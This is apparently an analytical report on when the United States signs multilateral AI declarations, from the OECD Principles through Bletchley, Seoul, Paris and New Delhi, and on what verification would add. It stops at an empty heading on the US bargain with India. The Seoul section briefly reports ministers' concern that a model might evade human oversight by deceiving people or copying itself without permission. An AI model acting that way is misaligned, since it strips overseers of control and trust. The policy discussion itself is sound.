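# When the United States signs multilateral AI declarations, and what verification would add

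## What an AI declaration is and how the United States joins one

A declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) is a joint statement in which governments set out principles or promises about the technology without taking on legal duties. Governments have issued these declarations since 2019, some on civilian AI and some on military AI, usually at the end of a summit. The United States has signed several and refused others, occasionally within the same month, and it will face the choice again at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The consequences of a signature for the United States, and its value to others, depend first on its legal status.

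*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) divides the tools for governing military technology into hard law, meaning formal rules with legal force, and soft law, meaning measures that shape behavior without strict legal mandates or enforcement. Both civil and military AI declarations are soft law.

### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

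The Constitution lets the United States bind itself abroad by treaty, which is one way to do so. The president negotiates the treaty and can ratify it only if the Senate consents by a two-thirds majority. Some ratified treaties have the same rank as federal statutes in American courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. Presidents now seldom make treaties. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements from 1939 to 1989.

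An executive agreement binds the country under international law as a treaty does, but it doesn't need the two-thirds vote. The president needs authority for it from an earlier treaty, a statute, or his own powers under Article II of the Constitution. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020), if he relies on Article II alone, he may accept only obligations that he can carry out on his own constitutional authority.

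A political declaration is neither of these. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) explains that the Constitution does not mention non-binding instruments and that presidents do not submit them to the Senate. The Senate votes on whether to consent to a legal obligation, and a declaration contains none.

State Department lawyers decide which category a document belongs to, chiefly by looking at what the parties intended. Their rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), give the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as the example of a document with political or moral weight but no legal force. In it, 35 governments from both sides of the Cold War agreed on principles for European security. A text's title does not determine whether it is binding, and a "memorandum of understanding"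 may be either. Vague wording usually suggests that the parties did not intend to be legally bound, and the rules give the example of a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". However, Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter are binding even though their wording is about as general.

The executive branch therefore decides alone whether to join a declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has justified every non-binding instrument it has reported by citing the president's Article II authority to communicate with foreign governments and to choose the form of diplomacy. The Supreme Court has declined to rule on the executive's broader claim to exclusive power over diplomatic relations.

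Joining a declaration is simple. A host government circulates a draft, officials negotiate the wording, and each government that accepts the result lets the host list its name. For a binding agreement, an American agency must first get authority from the State Department through the Circular 175 procedure, in which officials review the draft and its legal basis. A non-binding text needs no such authorization, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, notes in *International Commitments* (2026). Under the rules, agencies are only advised to consult the department early, partly to ensure that the text is clearly non-binding.

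A declaration is easy to join, but it gives the president no new powers. If he promises that American companies will let outsiders test their models, the companies have no duty to do so until Congress passes a statute or an agency with the necessary authority writes a rule. Until then, he can ask them to cooperate or use powers he already holds, such as those over government purchasing and export controls.

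### What Congress learns about it

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after discovering that presidents had made military agreements without its knowledge. The Act at first covered only binding agreements, and presidents increasingly used texts that fell outside it. Congress closed this gap in December 2022 with an amendment that took effect in September 2023. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026) credits research by the law professors Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith with moving Congress to act.

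Under the current rule the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, every month, the text of each "qualifying non-binding instrument" that the government finalized in the month before, with a description of the legal authority for it. The department must also publish these texts on its website within 120 days of their taking effect. A non-binding instrument qualifies on either of two grounds:

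- officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or
- the chair or the senior minority member of one of the two committees asks for it in writing.

The written request can be effective. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used it to seek the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people the United States had removed, and the Secretary of State then submitted the diplomatic notes.

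Two exceptions matter for AI. Instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies never qualify, even on request. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, texts that come out of the regular work of bodies such as the United Nations or the G20, and are published within 30 days, usually do not count as significant enough to go to Congress. A summit declaration that its host posts the same day may well fall under this second exception, although the rule does not mention AI summits and leaves officials room to judge.

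Reporting of AI declarations has been mixed so far. The Congressional Research Service lists a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" among the reported instruments. This is apparently the American-led declaration of 2023 on military AI, so the defense exception seems to depend on whose authority the signatory used, not on the subject. The founding declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on the supply chains behind AI, dates from December 12, 2025. It does not appear on the State Department's list of January 30, 2026, which has twelve instruments, including five on health and five on the transfer of third-country nationals. Its absence proves little, because it may be on another month's list. GAO found that the department reported a quarter of non-binding instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025,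 and that it missed the publication deadline for agreements and instruments about half the time.

The courts may tighten disclosure under the Act. The publisher of the legal magazine Lawfare sued the State Department in March 2026 over unpublished texts, and on August 31 a federal court let most of the case go ahead, calling the Act "a quintessential public-disclosure law". Even perfect disclosure would inform Congress without giving it a veto. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that transparency is not consent, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in its report on the amendment, described the Act as only a starting point that does not replace consultation.

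### How a later president leaves

Hollis points out that a government can usually end a non-binding commitment at once, and that breaking it brings no legal sanction. President Trump left the non-binding 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 by announcing it. By contrast, when the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement, which is binding, it had to wait a year for the withdrawal to take effect.

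When a new administration stops acting on a declaration, it often doesn't announce the change, and the country's name stays on the host's web page. A signature from 2023 is therefore good evidence of what the Biden administration was willing to accept, but weak evidence of what its successor feels obliged to do.

### Signing, joining a consensus, voting and attending

News reports often describe a country as having "backed" or "agreed to" an AI text. The phrase covers four different acts.

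*Signing* a declaration, which diplomats also call endorsing it, means agreeing to be listed as a supporter. Usually no one physically signs anything, and no ratification follows. A government that dislikes the text cannot vote against it, and its name does not appear on the list. Unless the government explains its absence, readers cannot tell a deliberate refusal from an oversight or a late reply.

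*Joining a consensus* requires less, because a government only has to refrain from objecting. The chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted on behalf of all. A government that stays silent may want the wording, or it may have decided that a paragraph it can ignore is not worth a public quarrel. It can still read out a statement afterwards that distances it from particular passages.

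*Voting* in the UN General Assembly shows each participating government's position more clearly, because it is recorded as a yes, a no or an abstention. However, most Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and a yes vote does not make a country a signatory. The Assembly also adopts many resolutions without a vote, and these are consensus texts.

*Attending without signing* commits a government to nothing, though summit photographs often don't show who signed. The Conversation reported that at the 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, 61 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", while 30 others, including China, sent a government representative but did not endorse it. Counting every delegation as a supporter would have overstated support by about half.

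### Why governments bother, and the case that they should not

The most obvious reason to use a non-binding text is speed. In a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the United States praised non-binding instruments for recording shared understandings with "minimal procedural or other requirements". A treaty on AI would take years to negotiate and then need 67 votes in a full Senate, while the technology changes within months. Non-binding texts are also common in American diplomacy. According to Hollis, they made up 88 of the 311 instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025.

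Declarations also give officials a common vocabulary. Governments that have agreed on what counts as a "frontier model" (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) can argue about how to test one, and later rules can use the same definition.

The standard objection to these declarations is that they don't change what anybody does. No court will hear a complaint, no penalty follows a breach, and the wording is often too loose for anyone to prove a breach. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* opens by stating that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". Probably no defense ministry would admit to falling short of that.

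Defenders reply that governments suffer politically when they break public promises, and that loose texts can lead to strict ones. Their best example is the Helsinki Final Act, which asked governments to give notice of military maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 the same group of states adopted the Stockholm Document, which also had no legal force but lowered the threshold and let each state demand an inspection on another's territory. A binding treaty on conventional forces in Europe followed in 1990. A skeptic can answer that the inspections came only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, and that the document merely recorded the change. That seems to me too strong, since negotiators in the 1980s could build on an existing forum and set of notification rules. But Helsinki hardly shows that vague texts become strict on their own.

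The case shows that legal force and precision are separate properties. Some articles of the UN Charter are vague even though they are binding, and the Stockholm Document was precise without being legally binding. The complaint that declarations are empty therefore applies more to their wording than to their legal status, and drafters can improve the wording without involving the Senate.

### Verification and its neighbors

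When a declaration is worded precisely, people can ask whether a government is keeping its commitments. People often confuse four terms for what happens next, and arms control has a clear example of each.

*Reporting* is a party's own account of what it has done. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention submit yearly forms on matters such as their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but the convention has no inspectors to check these forms.

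*Transparency* means making information available to anyone, whether or not a commitment exists. In 2010, for example, the United States disclosed that its nuclear stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. No agreement required it to publish the figure, and outsiders could not count the warheads themselves. The Case-Zablocki Act provides similar transparency by making the texts of American commitments public, but it does not address whether anyone is keeping them.

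*Enforcement* is how others respond to a breach. For example, in 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators attributed chemical attacks to its air force.

*Verification* comes between reporting and penalties. It consists of procedures that give one party evidence, not taken solely on trust, that another is keeping a commitment. A report becomes verification only when someone other than its author can test it. A text without legal force can include demanding checks. Under the 2015 Iran deal, for example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium against a ceiling of 300 kilograms. But such a text cannot keep a party from leaving. The United States withdrew in May 2018, when the inspectors' measurements still put the stock below the ceiling.

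## The signatures of 2019 to 2024: OECD, Bletchley and Seoul

From 2019 to 2024 the United States joined most of the civilian AI texts that its allies proposed, under a Republican president and then a Democratic one. The first came in May 2019, when the Trump administration and 41 other governments adopted the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organization of mostly wealthy democracies.

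### The OECD Principles

Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, explained the OECD Principles on behalf of the Commerce Department. Five principles concern the development and use of AI: inclusive growth, human-centered values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Five recommendations for governments are to prioritize AI research, support the industry around it, keep policy friendly to innovation, attend to the effects on workers and cooperate internationally. None of the ten includes a number or a deadline. The OECD acknowledged that the Principles had no legal force but pointed to its older privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws, including American ones.

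Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, gave the administration's reasons in a Paris speech that the database LittleSis reproduces. He said that American officials had helped draft the Principles and that the result favored "flexible, light touch policy environments". He warned that a rush to regulate would give authoritarian governments the competitive edge. Kratsios was using a text about trustworthy AI partly to argue against new rules. Alexander added that one reason to choose the OECD over other venues was that its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation.

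Signing also required the administration to change very little. President Trump had issued an executive order on AI in February 2019, and the White House later wrote that the Principles reflected many of the same priorities. Fortune (2019) called them "mostly fluffy stuff" but still considered joining better than staying out. It also reported that the administration had just declined to join the Christchurch Call, a pledge against online extremism that New Zealand and France launched after the murder of 51 people at two mosques. The White House cited freedom of expression. The administration thus accepted general AI principles in the same month that it refused a technology pledge calling for action against particular content.

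### From refusal to membership: the Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France had announced a more ambitious project in December 2018. Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, described it as a panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. By January 2020 its sponsors had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI, and every member of the G7 group of large democracies except the United States supported it.

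In Simonite's WIRED article, Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, said the group "could be too heavy-handed" and that she expected it to duplicate the OECD's work. France's digital minister, Cédric O, replied that democracies needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model of AI surveillance to spread.

The United States joined the partnership on May 28, 2020. Kratsios, by then the chief technology officer, gave two reasons in an Associated Press report carried by Inquirer Technology, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). One was China's record of "twisting technology" against civil liberties, including attempts by Chinese companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition. The other was that the partnership had changed. He said American negotiators had insisted that it must not become a "standard-setting or policy-making body".

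The narrower scope probably explains the timing better than concern about China does, because O had already made the argument about China and the administration had still stayed out. By May, though, the United States had also taken over the G7 presidency, and its relations with Beijing had worsened during the pandemic. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) attributed the reversal to a fear that China would otherwise have too much influence in the group. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the membership, because the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists fourteen countries and the European Union, but not China. Kratsios himself was worried about Chinese influence at the UN.

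Members agreed to support responsible AI in line with the OECD Principles and to bring experts together in four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD hosted the secretariat, which partly answered Parker's complaint about duplication. No member had to change a law or report on its companies.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The Biden administration was more willing to regulate AI at home. GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* recounts that on October 30, 2023, the president signed an executive order that directed six departments to work on AI under existing statutes. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including China, issued a joint declaration.

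In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It was notable that the United States and China said this together. The undertakings were mild. Governments would identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop "risk-based policies" at home, including more openness from companies, better tests and more public expertise, while recognizing that national approaches might differ. The text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and the only item with a date is the hope of meeting again in 2024.

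The host at Bletchley listed "the countries represented", so attending was equivalent to endorsing the declaration. New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later, in October 2024.

A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a session of ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, without China. The participants agreed that models need testing for dangerous capabilities both before and after release. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, and they planned to share results, when safe, with countries where companies would release those models. These were the summit's most concrete promises, but they appeared in a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of a discussion and had even less formal weight than the declaration.

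At the summit, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to run such tests. The Biden administration set up an American one within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. It produced four texts, three from governments and one from companies. Leaders issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Ministers from a larger group issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) contains the companies' pledges. A separate Seoul summit that September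 dealt with military AI.

| Text | Who joined | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Ten countries, including the United States, and the EU | Support AI safety institutes and cooperation among them |
| Statement of Intent | The same group | Develop an international network for the science of AI safety |
| Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU | Work out when a model's risks become severe, with proposals due before the next summit |
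| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework before the next summit |

The ministers came closest to a commitment that outsiders could check. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the summit in France in February 2025. This ambition had a specific subject and date, though it was not a promise. China attended and joined the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not on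 the list of signatories.

The companies accepted more than the governments did. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it would stay within them and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, China's Zhipu and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. The wording on outside scrutiny was much weaker. Companies had to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public took part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by reporting that they took no part. A note in the text adds that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the companies did not agree on who would assess this.

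These pledges did not depend on who was president. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published frameworks by the time the French summit opened. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organizations had joined by February 7, 2025. But publishing a framework is only reporting, and outsiders still need access to a company's tests to learn whether it has followed its own rules.

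### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he returned to office, January 20, 2025. He announced no withdrawal from the Bletchley or Seoul texts, and the British government's page for the Bletchley Declaration still listed the United States in June 2026. But American officials now wanted to discuss a different subject. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice President Vance had sought a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios led the American delegation as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

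It would be hard to show that this broke the Bletchley Declaration. The administration could say that it has risk-based policies suited to national circumstances, and cite its April 2025 guidance. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that this guidance tells federal agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The guidance covers the government's own use of AI, whereas the declaration was mainly about frontier models, but the declaration's wording is loose enough to allow this defense.

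The Seoul Ministerial Statement is a better test because it had a target date, the French summit. The summit took place, but governments adopted no common thresholds for severe risk. The new administration is not solely to blame, since it had been in office for three weeks and Biden's officials had had eight months. The United States is not solely to blame either, because 26 other countries and the EU had stated the same ambition. Nobody had the job of collecting the proposals or asking publicly where they were, so no government had to explain itself when the date passed.

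The safety institutes fared better, though under new names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network foreseen in Seoul had begun work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025).

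Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Brookings wrote three months later that the American center "still convenes" the network, which seems to overstate its role. But the United States has not disowned the project. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits the center with founding the network in November 2024, when the center was still called a safety institute. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the members have since published agreed practices for automated tests of AI models and met again in Seoul.

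The promise to build a network has therefore lasted longer than the plan for thresholds. A likely reason is that the network had staff and a technical task, measuring what models can do, which the new administration also found useful. No office was responsible for the thresholds, and they were a step toward limits on American companies.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Biden administration also signed one AI text that, unlike the others, is a treaty. On September 5, 2024, in Vilnius, it joined nine other signatories of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Eunews, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU and does not include the United States.

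Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists separate chapters on legal remedies, risk management and oversight of the treaty. Parties can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies by other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records declarations by the EU and Norway that they will apply the obligations directly, and by Ukraine that it will use other measures. The United States made no declaration when it signed, so it never said which option it would take.

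The US signature has not yet led to ratification. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. The Dutch register lists only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council member. It lists none by Britain, Norway or Japan, so the United States is not alone in the delay. Still, neither Biden, who had four months left in office when the United States signed, nor Trump appears to have sent the convention to the Senate.

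Trump has not withdrawn the American signature on the AI convention, and the treaty register lists no renunciation by the United States. He did take that step with the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Obama administration had signed in 2013. In 2019 he told the United Nations that the United States would not become a party to it. Such a notice ends a signatory's duty under customary law not to defeat the object of the treaty. The administration has had little to gain from a formal exit from the AI convention, because the convention is not in force and the United States has no duty to ratify it.

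## Refusal in Paris, signature in New Delhi

The Trump administration refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Both summits belonged to the series that began at Bletchley Park. The president was the same both times, but the wording of the declaration, the host country and America's trade relations with the host all differed, so separating these possible causes takes some work.

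### The Paris statement

France held the AI Action Summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. The Trump administration was then three weeks old. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron had turned the summit series away from safety and toward investment and AI adoption, and Vice President JD Vance clearly agreed with the shift. But there was disagreement over the final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet".

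The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India both signed. The text's six priorities include wider access to AI, good effects on jobs, "avoiding market concentration" and more coordination in international governance. The concrete actions were modest. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also supported a network of observatories studying AI's effects on the job market.

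None of this would have required a new American law, but two passages fit poorly with the new administration's views. In one, the participants reaffirmed their commitment to start two United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel. In the other, they acknowledged the AI work of many institutions, including UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the EU, whose digital laws Vance would attack in his summit speech.

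### Why the United States and Britain stayed out

The United States never gave an official reason for its refusal. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that it "declined to set out its reasons". Most accounts explain the refusal by citing Vance's February 11 speech. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). *AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported his warning that excessive regulation could kill the technology. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) quotes his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

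According to CSIS, Vance criticized specific European laws. He said the EU's Digital Services Act pushed American companies toward censorship, and its data protection law burdened small firms until they gave up on the European market. The Paris statement, however, contains no rules for companies and no penalties, so a dislike of regulation can't fully explain why the United States refused to sign it.

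CSIS offers an explanation that fits better, writing that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. CSIS doesn't say who reported this, so its account is weaker evidence than a government statement would be. But each objection matches wording in the text and what American officials said in public over the following year.

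Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the environmental language was not the obstacle. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. On the day of the refusal, the prime minister's office had worded it slightly differently, saying the statement did not reflect the British position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

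Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, questioned the British explanation, telling the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had urged governments not to sign because it considered the statement vague and unambitious. The United States and Britain appear together in the headlines as the two refusals, although the United States reportedly thought the text contained too much international governance and Britain said the text was not clear enough about it.

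### The two texts compared

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, gives the final text, which is organized around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as access to AI resources, science, and skills. The two declarations address many of the same topics in different words.

| Point | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
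|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | AI should be "inclusive"; concern for gender equality, linguistic diversity and inequality between countries | Affordable access for all countries and benefits for "all sections of society"; the word "inclusive" does not appear |
| Sustainability | AI should be "sustainable for people and the planet" | AI systems should be energy efficient; the word "sustainable" does not appear |
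| International governance | More coordination; support for the UN dialogue and scientific panel | International cooperation, with no mention of governance or the UN |
| Safety | "Trust and Safety" as a condition of AI's benefits; praise for Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI"; the word "safety" does not appear |
| Sovereignty | No mention, though countries should own their "transition strategies" | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" and national laws |
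| "Voluntary" | Once, about commitments made at earlier summits | Ten times, mostly about the summit's own initiatives |

The Paris and New Delhi texts differ most in substance on international governance. Signing in Paris would have committed the administration politically to the UN's Global Dialogue, which a senior administration official condemned by name a year later. The New Delhi text endorses no institution that could set rules and mentions "existing international and other initiatives" without naming any.

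On inclusion and the environment, the New Delhi Declaration differs from the Paris text mostly in vocabulary. It opens with the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, and it acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. The US administration accepted these subjects once the drafters had presented inclusion as access and the environment as efficiency, which suggests that it had not objected to the subjects themselves. A country that exports AI would also want cheap, efficient systems to spread quickly. The words that might have troubled American officials, such as "gender equality", "human rights" and "diversity", appear in the Paris text but not in the New Delhi one.

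The New Delhi declaration refers to security where earlier declarations referred to safety. It says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and it recognizes technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". It does not mention thresholds for dangerous capabilities, testing before release or the potential for catastrophic harm, which the United States had acknowledged at Bletchley under President Biden.

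The New Delhi Declaration uses the phrase "take note" six times, for items such as a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI applications that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. Diplomats use the phrase to record that something exists without approving it or promising to support it. The things the declaration "recognizes" are usually voluntary too, such as the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practices for making AI systems trustworthy. A government could sign the declaration and then ignore all of these projects without contradicting the text.

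The New Delhi declaration places equally light demands on companies. It recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security but doesn't describe any, and it has no counterpart to the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a company had failed to meet the signatories' expectations.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, saw the American signature as evidence of the declaration's agenda. In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), she called the declaration "one that is AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive in the same report, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urging governments to build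 binding ones on them. But a list of noted projects gives later negotiators less to build on than the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds did.

### The week of the signature

Officials had settled the wording well before the delegations arrived. The EU began preparing in mid-January, when its officials recorded the European Commission's plan to discuss a summit text (Austrian Parliament, *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). On February 10, a "revised" draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to a working party in Brussels. The final text only corrects that draft's grammar and spelling and removes a blank for the number of countries. Three days later, EU governments received the same wording in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), so that the Commission could endorse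 it in New Delhi.

The declaration's text was therefore finished, and India was collecting signatures. It had planned to publish the declaration on Friday, February 20, but its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed publication by a day. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatories and hoped for over 80.

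On the same Friday, Michael Kratsios gave the speech that seemed to rule out an American signature. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the administration had said so many times. He argued that AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue and similar forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and he compared the danger to what had happened to nuclear power, which he said countries had left unused for decades. He said that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" served as excuses for bureaucracy and centralization, and that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

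Kratsios supported some regulation. He said that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that earning their trust requires rules that protect the public. He wanted Congress to pass a national framework protecting children, workers and intellectual property, and he preferred rules for particular sectors and uses to general ones.

He mostly offered other governments technology. He said countries could have "real AI sovereignty" by building on American chips, models and cloud services while keeping their data at home. He announced financing, including loans, for countries that could not afford this, a program to include countries' own AI companies in American export packages, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers. Brookings noted how far he had adapted his pitch to the hosts' preferred theme, since many countries at the summit wanted more control over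 their own AI.

India published the declaration on Saturday, February 21, with the United States on the list. The one day between the speech and the publication does not show when Washington agreed, though news reports emphasized the reversal. Nobody has said when it did, and it may already have been among Vaishnaw's 70 on Friday. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) covers the speech and the export programs but not the declaration. That omission is weak evidence of reluctance, because the White House released the account on the day of the speech, before India published the declaration.

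The speech and the signature can largely be reconciled, because Kratsios rejected global governance and the New Delhi Declaration doesn't set up any. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, found the declaration's language on industry-led measures and innovation in line with the administration's positions. Brookings inferred more broadly that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. However, Kratsios also advised governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", and a critic could fairly describe the declaration in those words.

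### Counting the signatories

Published totals for New Delhi range from 70 to 91, mainly because the list kept growing. On February 21, TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organizations. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, also gives a total of 88. Two days later, MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) put the total at 89. The Indian embassy also lists 89, made up of 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. By March 12, Brookings counted 91 countries and organizations, as does Vikaspedia, an Indian reference site. Most likely, one country joined over the weekend and two more signatories followed within three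 weeks.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports 89 countries "and the EU", which seems to be a mistake, because the 89 apparently already includes the EU. The Paris figures vary less. Canada's list has 60 names, and CSIS counts 61.

Fifty-one countries appear on both the Canadian list for Paris and the embassy's list for New Delhi. The New Delhi list adds 36 countries that had not signed in Paris, including the United States, Britain, Russia, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Seven Paris signatories are missing from it, among them South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand. A text that Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States can all sign in the same week is unlikely to require much of any of them. Vaishnaw wanted a high number of signatories, which gave India a reason to keep the text undemanding.

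Like the United States, Britain refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi. By its own stated test, it should have refused again, because the New Delhi text offers no clarity on global governance and its passage on security has less substance than anything Britain had asked for. Either British priorities had changed, or refusing had become more awkward once every other G7 member was willing to sign. The tariff negotiations between the United States and India can't directly explain Britain's signature.

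### The American bargain with India

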